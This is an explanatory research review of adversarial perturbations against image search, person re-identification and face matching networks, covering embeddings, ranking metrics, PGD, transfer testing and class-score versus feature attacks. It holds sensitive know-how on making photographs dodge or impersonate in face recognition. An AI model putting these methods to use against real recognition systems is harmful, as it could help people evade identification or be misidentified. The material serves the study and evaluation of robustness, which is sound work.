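# Transfer of adversarial perturbations to image retrieval, person re-identification and face matching models

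## How image search, person re-identification and face matching compare images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a neural network give a wrong result. Most early research on such perturbations concerned classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. Image search, person re-identification (finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras) and face matching instead measure how similar two images are. An attacker often has no access to the network inside such a system and has to compute the perturbation on another network, hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the system under attack.

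### Ordering a gallery by similarity

All of these systems compare images using embeddings. An embedding is the vector that a network computes for an image, and developers train the network to give nearby vectors to images of the same person or object. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that turns each face into 128 numbers. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), an early study of attacks on image retrieval, uses 2,048 numbers from near the end of a standard network, ResNet-50.

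To run a search, the system computes an embedding for the submitted image (the query) and for every stored image (the gallery), then sorts the gallery by closeness to the query. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by highest similarity.

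In a two-dimensional example, the query's embedding is at 0 degrees, the true match is at 20 degrees, and two images of other people are at 50 and 90 degrees. Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.940, 0.643 and 0, so the true match ranks first.

Recall at K is the share of queries with a correct match among the first K results. If the first result is correct for 88 of 100 queries, recall at 1 is 88%. If another 9 queries have their first correct match in places 2 to 10, recall at 10 is 97%. Zheng and colleagues report roughly these figures for their re-identification model before any attack. Re-identification researchers usually call recall at 1 "rank-1 accuracy".

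Recall ignores everything after the first correct match. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* that a gallery from a large camera network usually holds several correct matches, some much harder to find than others. Mean average precision (mAP) counts all of them. To compute it, one finds the share of correct results up to and including each correct match, averages these shares for each query, and then averages over all queries. A query with correct matches at ranks 1 and 4 scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If the second match drops to rank 40, the score falls to 0.525, but recall at 1 does not change.

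Some attacks aim to move one particular stored image in the ranking. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures their effect with the rank percentile, which is the image's position divided by the size of the gallery. An image ranked 500th in a gallery of 10,000 has a rank percentile of 5%, and an image picked at random has an expected value of 50%.

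### Verification and identification

In one-to-one verification, a face matcher accepts two images as the same person if the distance between their embeddings falls below a threshold. In an illustration by Schroff and colleagues, squared distances range from 0 to 4, and a threshold of 1.1 classifies every pair shown correctly. For embeddings of length 1, that threshold corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees between them.

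The false accept rate is the share of pairs of different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. If it accepts 100 out of 100,000 such pairs, the rate is 0.1%. An operator normally chooses a tolerable rate and sets the threshold to match. A stricter threshold accepts fewer pairs of different people but rejects more pairs of the same person, so the success rate of an attack on a face matcher means little without the false accept rate at which the researchers measured it.

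One-to-many identification compares one face with a whole gallery. In *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, a presentation of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) summarize verification as "same person or not?" and one-to-many search as "who? where? when?". Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, describe identification as verification repeated between the query and every identity in the gallery. The larger the gallery, the more accurate each comparison must be. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, report NIST tests on a gallery of 12 million people. They calculate that to limit false matches to 1 in 400 searches for an absent person, a single comparison can produce a false match only about once in 5 billion times.

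It also matters whether a person reviews the search results. In police investigations the threshold is effectively zero, so the system returns a list of candidates for a person to review. Given good portrait photographs, the best algorithms in the NIST tests failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of such searches. Where nobody reviews the list, the operator has to set a threshold, and accuracy drops. When the threshold limited false matches to one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3 and 5% of the people who were in it. In thousands of mugshot searches, the right image ranked first but its score could still fall below an operational threshold. Someone can therefore avoid an automatic match if their score is low enough, even if their image still ranks first.

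To reject people who are not in the gallery, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) replaces the simple threshold with a classifier based on where the top-ranked person's other stored photographs appear in the list.

### Open-set use and the standard datasets

In a closed-set test, every identity also appears in the training data, so a system can predict a label. Search and matching systems usually have to handle products or people that were not in their training data, as when a shop adds products after training its search network or a camera records new passers-by. Liu and colleagues call this setting open set. They state that for nearest-neighbour search to be perfect, the largest distance between the embeddings of two images of one person must be smaller than the smallest distance between those of two different people. This is difficult for faces because one person's photographs vary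 a great deal and different people can look alike.

Ye and colleagues use "open set" differently, to describe re-identification in which the person in the query may be missing from the gallery. According to *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020), that problem had received relatively little attention, partly because no public dataset had been designed for it. The sense used by Liu and colleagues is the important one for adversarial perturbations, because in that setting the attacker has no correct label to attack.

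Benchmarks reproduce the open-set condition by keeping the classes for training and testing apart. In the standard split of Market-1501, 751 people supply the training images and another 750 supply the test images. The datasets that recur in research on attacks are these:

- Market-1501 (2015): 32,668 images of 1,501 pedestrians from six cameras on a university campus.
- CUHK03 (2014): 13,164 images of 1,467 pedestrians from two cameras.
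- DukeMTMC (2017): 36,411 images of 1,404 pedestrians from eight cameras.
- MSMT17 (2018): 126,441 images of 4,101 pedestrians from fifteen cameras.
- CUB-200-2011: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 100 species for training and 100 for testing.
- Stanford Online Products: product photographs, used to test image search.
- LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild): 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, long the usual academic test of face verification.

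Re-identification datasets differ a good deal in difficulty. The best rank-1 accuracy in the survey by Ye and colleagues was 96.2% on Market-1501 and 82.3% on MSMT17. They also note that re-identification models usually lose much of their accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another, even without an attack. Any measurement of an attack across datasets has to use this lower accuracy as its baseline.

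### Training an embedding network

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two main ways to train a face network, both of which are also common in re-identification. One is to train a classifier and keep only the part that produces the embedding f. During training, a final layer turns f into one score per training identity, p = Wf + b, where W holds a set of weights for each identity. The network learns to give the correct identity the highest score. Developers then remove the final layer because its weights correspond to people who will not appear when the network is used.

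Schroff and colleagues objected that taking embeddings from a layer inside a classifier is indirect, because one has to hope that the layer will also work for new faces. Deng and colleagues agree that ordinary classification training separates the training identities without making the embeddings distinct enough for open-set use, so they make the training task harder. They scale the embeddings and the columns of W to length 1, so that each score depends only on the angle θ between an image's embedding and the column for an identity, which acts as a kind of centre for that person's images. For the correct identity they replace cos θ with cos(θ + m), where the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. This requires an image to lie much closer to its own centre than plain classification does. At test time they keep only the network that produces the embedding, which consists of 512 numbers.

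The other way is to train on the distances directly. FaceNet does so with the triplet loss, which compares an anchor image a with a positive p (another image of the same person) and a negative n (an image of someone else):

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

The loss is zero when the squared distance from the anchor to the negative exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the positive by at least the margin m. Schroff and colleagues set m to 0.2, and Zhou and colleagues use the same value in their ranking models, but with unsquared distances. With the anchor at 0 degrees, the positive at 20 and the negative at 50, the squared distances are 0.12 and 0.71, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet.

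Most triplets soon become that easy, so the choice of triplets matters. Always choosing the hardest negatives can make training collapse early, with the network giving every image the same embedding, so Schroff and colleagues looked for negatives that are hard but still farther from the anchor than the positive is. For re-identification, Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, got their best results with a "batch hard" rule. For each anchor, this rule selects the most distant image of the same person and the closest image of anyone else in the current training batch. *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) still describes triplet loss as a standard approach and uses the batch-hard version. Many re-identification models combine triplet loss with a classification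 loss.

### Computing a perturbation

Attackers keep an adversarial perturbation hard to see by limiting how much any pixel can change. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is measured on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, every pixel may change by up to 8, so a pixel of value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Zheng and colleagues tested budgets from 2 to 16.

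The usual way to find a harmful change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test of a classifier's robustness. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the attacker gets closer to the goal, and it works as a short loop:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
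2. Compute the loss and its gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the range 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the current image x with clip(x + α · sign(∇J(x))), where J is the loss. An attacker who wants to lower the loss subtracts the step instead. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. Zheng and colleagues use iterative attacks that follow nearly the same loop, moving each pixel by 1 per round for 20 rounds with a budget of 16.

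Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested classifiers of small images, so their results are weaker evidence about embedding networks, but PGD has remained the default. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

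Nothing in the loop requires a label. If the attacker replaces the classification loss with one that depends on embeddings, the same steps will move an image's embedding away from its matches or towards another image. Suppose that a perturbation moves the query in the earlier example from 0 to 60 degrees and leaves the gallery untouched:

| Stored image | Similarity before | Rank before | Similarity after | Rank after |
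|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match, 20° | 0.940 | 1 | 0.766 | 3 |
| Other person, 50° | 0.643 | 2 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Other person, 90° | 0 | 3 | 0.866 | 2 |

For this query, recall at 1 falls from 1 to 0 and average precision from 1 to 1/3. The same shift may affect a face matcher differently. If the matcher accepts any pair less than 45 degrees apart, it rejects both strangers before the attack and accepts both afterwards, but it still accepts the true match, which is now 40 degrees away. With a threshold of 35 degrees, it would accept both strangers after the attack and reject the true match.

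## What it means for a perturbation to transfer without shared labels

When two classifiers share the same labels, it is easy to tell whether a perturbation transfers. The attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate model, and submits the perturbed image to another, the victim model. The attack succeeds if the victim model gives a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the wrong label the attacker chose.

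To tell whether a perturbation transfers between embedding networks, a tester has to look at distances within the victim model and how they affect the ranking or match decision. The networks output no labels to check, and the tester can't compare embeddings from the source and victim models directly because each model has its own coordinates and often its own number of dimensions.

### Measures of success

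In image search and re-identification, researchers usually report how far recall at 1 or mAP falls when perturbed queries replace clean ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tests attacks on networks that match images with text, instead reports the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the first k results. This measure excludes queries the victim model already got wrong.

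The rank percentile is more informative if the attacker wants to move one stored image. The starting percentile depends on the goal, because Zhou and colleagues pick images at random when they try to raise them in the ranking, but from the top 1% when they try to lower them.

A perturbation succeeds against a face matcher if it lowers the perturbed photograph's similarity to an unperturbed photograph of the same person below the match threshold (dodging), or raises its similarity to a photograph of a chosen other person above that threshold (impersonation).

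A targeted attack on image search perturbs a query image so that it retrieves the same results as a chosen target image. For example, in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) perturb a picture of a flower so that it returns the search results for a picture of a tower. They measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the target, and compare their mAP as queries.

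These measures can disagree about a single image. Suppose that a gallery of 10,000 faces contains one photograph of the person in the query, and that the system accepts matches with a similarity of at least 0.40. The attacker wants the person to pass for someone else:

| Stored photograph | Similarity before | Rank before | Similarity after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.80 | 1 | 0.45 | 3 |
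| Chosen other person | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.30 | 60 |

Recall at 1 falls from 1 to 0, but recall at 10 does not change. The system still accepts the true match, so dodging has failed. The chosen person's rank percentile improves from 50% to 0.6%, but impersonation has also failed because the similarity score of 0.30 is below the threshold.

Published results show the same kind of disagreement. In *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), the attacker inserts one image into a document collection and tries to make the search return it for every query. On two recent embedding networks, the image never ranked first but sometimes reached the top five, so whether the attack succeeded depends on which rank counts as success.

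Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* that a larger drop in similarity can come with a lower success rate. They used LowKey, a method for hiding one's photographs from face recognition, against systems that shared a network but used different programs to find and crop the face. With the Dlib detector, perturbed photographs kept an average similarity of 0.56 to their originals, and 96% evaded a match. With the OpenCV detector, the average similarity was only 0.39, but 66% evaded a match. Croft and colleagues set each system's match threshold separately, at a false accept rate of 5%, and the threshold for Dlib was presumably much higher.

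Success rates also hide differences when they are close to 0 or 100%. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, scored the same perturbed photographs after two different ways of preparing them for the network:

| Perturbation budget | Success rate, first preparation | Loss of success, second preparation | Change in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
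| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

Measured by success rate, the preparation matters a great deal at a budget of 16 but little at 8 or 32. The change in similarity is nearly the same at all three budgets. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the change in similarity as well, although they acknowledge that it cannot be converted into an error rate without a threshold and a population. It better measures what the perturbation does to the embedding, but the success rate is still what matters to somebody trying to avoid a match.

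### The effect of gallery size

A rank percentile of 1% means position 10 in a gallery of 1,000 images and position 10,000 in a gallery of a million. If a search engine shows 20 results per page, those positions are on pages 1 and 500. An attack that raises an image from 50% to 1% gets the same score in both galleries, but few users of the larger one would see the image. The image would need a percentile of 0.002% or lower to reach the first page there.

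In one white-box test, where the attacker had full access to the victim model, Zhou and colleagues raised random images from about 50% of the way down the ranking for a single query to an average of 1.0%. The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with 10,000 test images, so even 1.0% is about position 100. The perturbation budget was 77, far too large to be invisible. With a budget of 8, the average was 31.7%.

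The percentile understates the effect of an attack meant to push an image down the rankings. Moving an image from 1st to 21st place takes it off the first page of results, but among a million images this changes its percentile by only 0.002 points.

The content of the additional images also matters. If they resemble the existing gallery, about the same share of them will be closer to the query than the attacked image is, so its percentile stays about the same and its position worsens in proportion to the gallery's size. If they are unrelated to the query, the attacked image's position hardly changes and its percentile improves, so a researcher can make an attack look better by adding unrelated images.

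Larger face galleries contain more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which rank-1 accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of gallery size as galleries grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. Strangers' scores rose with gallery size, while the scores of true matches stayed about the same. A larger gallery therefore makes it easier for an attacker to push the true match out of first place, but harder to put one chosen person there. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) also found, with galleries of 10 to 330 people, that being matched to anybody at all becomes easier as the gallery grows.

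A larger gallery also needs a stricter threshold. At a false accept rate of 1%, a search among a million strangers would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015), which introduced tests with a million faces, describes only rates of 0.001% or 0.0001% as meaningful at that size. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on a much smaller scale. To keep wrong acceptances at 1%, one network needed a threshold of 0.228 when it compared a face with one stored photograph, 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine.

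### What the attacker has not seen

Researchers often call a test "black-box" without making clear what they hid from the attacker. There are at least six possibilities:

| Unseen component | What success shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A ready-made perturbation works on new pictures | Other networks |
| Gallery | The attacker need not know the competing images | Other networks |
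| Identities | The attack works on people or objects absent from training | Networks trained on different data |
| Training dataset | The attack works on an embedding learned from other data | Other architectures |
| Architecture | The attack works on a differently built network | Networks trained on different data |
| Image processing | The attack survives different cropping, resizing or compression | Other networks |

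The first row matters only for attacks that have to work on images the attacker hasn't seen. These include universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns meant for any image, and networks trained to generate perturbations. PGD computes a new perturbation for every image, so the attacker has always seen the image.

Attacks also differ in whether they require knowing the gallery images. To raise or lower a stored image's rank, Zhou and colleagues compare its distance from the query with the other candidates' distances, so they need to know those candidates. An attacker who only wants to move an image's embedding far from where it started doesn't need them.

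Every open-set benchmark tests unseen identities, but that alone does not show that a perturbation transfers without shared training labels. On Market-1501, for example, a surrogate and a victim trained on the standard split have learned from the same people, so they may have similar weaknesses even though the test identities are new to both.

Papers use "cross-dataset" for different tests, so two results with that label can measure different kinds of transfer. In *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024) call a test "cross-dataset" if the attacked images come from a different dataset than the images used to train the attack, and "cross-test" if the victim model was trained on a different kind of data from the attacked images. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware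 Textual Inversion* (2025), "cross-dataset" means that the victim model has the same architecture as the surrogate but was trained on another dataset.

An attack that succeeds when each component is hidden separately may still fail when all of them are hidden, as they may be in a commercial system. Croft and colleagues, for instance, varied the face detector but let the attacker use the victim's own network. Shared processing can also make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that some apparent transfer between face networks arose because both networks resized images in the same way.

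A failed attack is even harder to interpret, since another surrogate might have worked. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no test can cover every surrogate an attacker might use. They propose testing with at least three, including one that responds to images much as the victim model does and one that responds very differently. They measure this similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how two networks respond to the same inputs. They suggest a score of at least 0.55 for the similar surrogate and at most 0.35 for the dissimilar one. These cut-offs come from earlier work on standard image networks, and Cox and Bunzel report no experiment showing that they suit embedding networks.

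### Controls for a fair test

The first control is the victim model's score on clean images. Suppose an attack lowers one model's mAP from 80% to 40% and another's from 50% to 20%. The first model loses more percentage points, but the second loses a larger share of its clean mAP. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) therefore divides the mAP under attack by the clean mAP, which gives 0.5 and 0.4 in this example.

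In face matching, the clean score depends on the photograph used for comparison. An unperturbed photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself but a much lower similarity to other photographs of the same person. One attack that Croft and colleagues tried had almost no effect, leaving the similarity to the original at 0.99. The average similarity to nine other photographs of the same person was 0.47, so the clean score against other photographs is roughly 0.47.

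A second control is random noise of the same size, since a fragile victim model might fail on any disturbed image. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) found that Gaussian noise as strong as its perturbations had no significant effect on image search, whereas the perturbations cut mAP by an order of magnitude. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020) also found random noise weaker than adversarial perturbations in re-identification tests.

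The white-box result shows how well the attack works when it does not have to transfer. If it fails even then, the objective or the budget is to blame, and the test says nothing about transfer. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, report this reference alongside a no-attack score. Their victim is a system that replaces real faces with synthetic ones, guided by an ArcFace network. The attacker perturbs the input so that the output still reveals who the person was. The table gives the share of outputs that face recognition networks matched to the original person, averaged over several kinds of attack, from pixel noise to artificial snow:

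| Network used to compute the attack | False accept rate 0.1% | False accept rate 0.01% | False accept rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet classifier | 1.83% | 0.70% | 0.18% |
| ElasticFace, the best surrogate | 8.92% | 5.41% | 1.62% |
| ArcFace (white-box) | 20.09% | 14.71% | 7.26% |

The attack computed on ElasticFace, another face recognition network, achieves 44% of the white-box result at the loosest false accept rate and 22% at the strictest. So even an attack's success relative to the white-box result depends on the false accept rate.

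The stated false accept rate also has to match the actual one. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined the evaluations of thirteen methods for protecting photographs from face recognition, published between 2021 and 2026. Ten used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard networks. The thresholds date back to at least 2021, and none of the papers explains where they came from. They are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%, but the actual rate was between 2.3% and 5.4% when the networks received whole photographs, as they did in several of the evaluations.

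A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold in their own runs of two impersonation methods, the success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the other.

Finally, a fair comparison requires attacks to have the same perturbation budget. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that one attack may transfer better than another merely because it changes the image more. Croft and colleagues kept each method's default settings, which gave LowKey a budget of 8 and TIP-IM a budget of 12. TIP-IM's higher success against the OpenCV system, 84% compared with 66%, is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. Average budgets can also mislead. In one comparison by Parlayıcı and colleagues, two perturbations had the same average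 budget of 16, but one concentrated its changes on the face and peaked at 32.

Computing time can also change how attacks rank. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, compared attacks after equal running time instead of the usual fixed number of rounds. This reversed the ranking of two attacks because one ran nearly twice as fast as the other.

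## Attacking class predictions compared with attacking features

Many retrieval and re-identification networks are trained as classifiers, so an attacker with access to such a network can run PGD with either of two kinds of loss. A class-score attack changes the scores that the classification layer gives to the training identities, while a feature attack changes the embedding, often called the feature vector. Most published attacks target class scores, so attackers would like to reuse them, but the people or objects in the queries usually belong to none of the classes the network learned.

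### Why a class score moves the embedding

The classification layer computes p = Wf + b, so the score for training identity k is

p_k = W_k · f + b_k

where W_k is the set of weights for that identity. W and b stay fixed after training, so a perturbation can only change a score by changing f. An attack that lowers the score of the predicted identity therefore moves the embedding too, and usually takes it farther from its true matches. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason why attacks designed for classifiers also harm retrieval.

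However, the score p_k reflects only movement along W_k, so it does not change if the embedding f moves at right angles to W_k. The damage to the ranking therefore depends on how close W_k is to f. An attack might push f along −W_max, where W_max is the weights of the highest-scoring identity. For a training image, W_max might be 10 degrees from f, so the push is almost directly opposite to f. A person who was not in the training data has no weights of their own, and their highest-scoring identity is the training person they most resemble. W_max might then be 50 degrees from f, which puts −W_max 50 degrees off the direction opposite to f.

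The predicted identity can also change long before the ranking does. Suppose that b is zero, all vectors have length 1, and the vectors for the two highest-scoring identities lie 50 degrees to one side of f and 53 degrees to the other. Turning f by 2 degrees towards the second identity changes the prediction. But a true match that was 20 degrees from the query would still rank first if the next closest stored image was 50 degrees away.

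### Deriving the two directions

Zheng and colleagues compare their feature attack with three class-score attacks, which need no true label because they use the network's own prediction for the query. The fast gradient sign method lowers the score of the most likely identity in one step, and the basic iterative method does so in many small steps. The iterative least-likely class method instead raises the score of the least likely identity.

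If the attacker works on the scores themselves, the directions follow directly from the formula for p_k. The gradient of p_k with respect to f is W_k, so lowering the top score pushes f along −W_max and raising the lowest score pushes it along W_min. Zheng and colleagues use this simplification in their derivation. In practice, classifiers usually turn the scores into probabilities q_k = exp(p_k) / Σ exp(p_i), and the attacker changes log q_k, whose gradient is

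∂ log q_k / ∂f = W_k − Σ q_i W_i

Lowering the top probability then moves f away from the top identity and towards the others, in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the lowest probability moves f towards the least likely identity and away from those with high probabilities. In both cases, the formula contains only vectors for training identities, not one for the person in the query.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, the opposite-direction feature attack, leaves out the classification layer. Let v be the embedding of the clean query and u the embedding of the perturbed query, both scaled to length 1. The attacker lowers

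J = ‖u + v‖² = 2 + 2 u · v

This loss is 4 at the start, when the two embeddings are identical, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Its gradient with respect to u is 2(u + v), so the attacker pushes u in the direction −2(u + v), which is −4v in the first round.

That derivation ignores the scaling to length 1. With respect to the unscaled embedding f′, the gradient is (2 / ‖f′‖)(v − (u · v)u). This is zero when u equals v, because the similarity is then at its maximum. An attacker using this gradient has to start from a slightly altered image, such as a random point within the budget.

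If the attack succeeds completely, u equals −v and every similarity changes sign. Similarities of 0.940, 0.643 and 0 between the query and stored images become −0.940, −0.643 and 0, so the true match drops from first place to last.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses the same objective to test retrieval with CLIP-type networks, which learn from pairs of images and captions. It maximizes the squared distance ‖u − v‖², which equals 2 − 2 u · v. This distance and the loss used by Zheng and colleagues always add up to 4, so raising one lowers the other.

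### Tests with the victim's own classification layer

Zheng and colleagues ran all four attacks with full access to the victim model. The table shows results at a budget of 16. For the three retrieval tests, it gives recall at 1, the percentage of queries whose first result is correct. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes used as a closed-set control, it gives classification accuracy.

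| Attack | Market-1501, ResNet-50 | Market-1501, part-based model | CUB-200-2011 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 | 92.70 | 44.53 | 93.14 |
| Fast gradient sign (class score) | 8.49 | 37.11 | 8.74 | 14.95 |
| Basic iterative (class score) | 10.87 | 73.04 | 8.88 | 4.74 |
| Least-likely class (class score) | 4.87 | 72.51 | 9.60 | 0.03 |
| Opposite-direction (feature) | 0.68 | 34.00 | 1.81 | 0.06 |

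On the ordinary ResNet-50, class-score attacks caused most of the drop in first-result accuracy that a feature attack caused, but they were much less effective at pushing true matches further down the ranking. After the most effective class-score attack, 14.31% of Market-1501 queries still had a correct match in the first ten results, compared with 2.88% after the feature attack. On CUB-200-2011, the figures were 31.79% and 8.76%.

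The feature attack's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2, all four attacks left recall at 1 on Market-1501 between 81 and 84%, and the feature attack ranked third. At a budget of 8, the feature attack left recall at 11.02%, while the class-score attacks left it between 28.12 and 38.75%.

On CIFAR-10, where the test classes are the training classes, the feature attack was no longer ahead at making the first prediction wrong. At a budget of 4 it left 27.58% of first predictions correct, against 4.98% for the basic iterative method. At 16 it was about level with the least-likely class method. It was still far better at removing the correct class from the first five predictions, leaving it there for 0.76% of images, compared with 21.47% for the best class-score attack. This is because the class scores are Wf + b. If f becomes −f and b makes little difference, Wf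 becomes −Wf, so the class that had the highest score now has the lowest.

These results fit the explanation that class-score attacks work less well when there is no correct class to attack. They don't isolate that cause, because the CIFAR-10 and retrieval experiments also differ in image size, number of classes and network. A closer control would use one re-identification network and compare attacks on pictures of people it was trained on with attacks on pictures of new people.

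The evidence for the feature attack is weaker on the part-based model, which builds its embedding from separate regions of the picture. At a budget of 16, recall@1 was 34.00% under the feature attack and 37.11% under the one-step class-score attack. The gap was wider at a budget of 8, with 60.57% for the feature attack and 73.16% for the one-step attack. Both iterative class-score attacks left recall@1 above 72% even at a budget of 16.

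Zheng and colleagues don't explain why one step worked so much better than twenty. The one-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full 16, whereas an iterative attack can move a pixel back and forth and end with a smaller total change. Some of the damage may therefore come from the size of the perturbation. Random noise can also harm re-identification. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, Gaussian noise alone lowered rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 89.5% to 73.6%, while adversarial perturbations that also needed no labels lowered it to 0.7%. Zheng and colleagues report no noise control for the part-based model, so the near tie is hard to interpret.

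In their one test of transfer, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbed queries on a ResNet-50 and submitted them to a DenseNet-121. Recall at 1 fell from 89.96% to 10.24%, recall at 10 from 97.48% to 25.71%, and mAP from 73.39% to 7.88%. The feature attack therefore also works on a different architecture, although both networks were trained on the same Market-1501 images. They report no transfer results for the class-score attacks, so their experiment can't show that attacking features transfers better.

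A later journal version, *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), extends the experiments to five retrieval datasets. The feature attack consistently succeeded more often than the class-score attacks, and its perturbed queries also worked on retrieval models whose weights the attacker did not know.

### Combining a class loss with a ranking loss

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared losses in a different way in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. They trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for each picture, and changed only the loss used to train it. Their ranking loss works on embeddings, pulling different people together and pushing pictures of the same person apart. The victim was AlignedReID, a re-identification model with a clean rank-1 accuracy of 91.8% on Market-1501.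 With full access to the victim and a budget of 16, they obtained these results:

| Loss used to train the generator | Rank-1 after attack | mAP after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classification loss | 28.5% | 23.8% |
| Modified classification loss | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Ranking loss | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Modified classification loss plus ranking loss | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The conventional loss trains the generator to push every picture towards its least likely identity. The modified loss spreads part of that target evenly over all incorrect identities. This change halved the accuracy that remained after the attack, but the ranking loss alone reduced it further.

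The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues also trained the generator with a loss that keeps the picture looking natural. They attribute the poor result of 28.5% partly to a conflict between that loss and the conventional classification loss. The result for the combined loss is more informative. Adding class scores to the ranking loss lowered rank-1 accuracy from 4.5% to 1.4%, which suggests that they contain useful information the ranking loss does not capture. One difference from Zheng and colleagues' experiment may help explain this. The modified loss uses the correct identity of each training picture, so the generator learns from people whom the classification layer knows and only later perturbs pictures of strangers.

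### Classifiers trained separately from the victim

In the white-box comparisons by Zheng and Wang and their colleagues, the attacker used the victim's own classification layer, which is a considerable advantage. Training fits W to the victim's embedding, so a change in score always means that embedding has moved. An outside classifier has its own embedding and its own W, so lowering its scores moves the victim's embedding only to the extent that both networks respond to the same pixel details.

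Few studies test this case directly. A clean test would use a classifier that shares neither training data nor starting weights with the victim, compute a class-score perturbation and a feature perturbation on it at the same budget, and compare their effects on the victim's rankings. Each available experiment meets only some of these conditions.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, come closest to comparing the losses. They made universal perturbations for six models that retrieve photographs of landmarks. For the class-score version, they grouped images by their embeddings in the victim model, trained a classifier to predict the groups and computed a perturbation to fool it. They compared this with a perturbation that disrupts the order of whole ranked lists. The table gives the average share of the victim's clean retrieval scores that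 each perturbation removed. MAC and GeM are two ways of condensing a network's output into one embedding.

| Victim model | Attack on class labels | Attack on ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 48.33% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 67.96% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 63.72% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.27% | 62.60% |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.76% | 68.47% |

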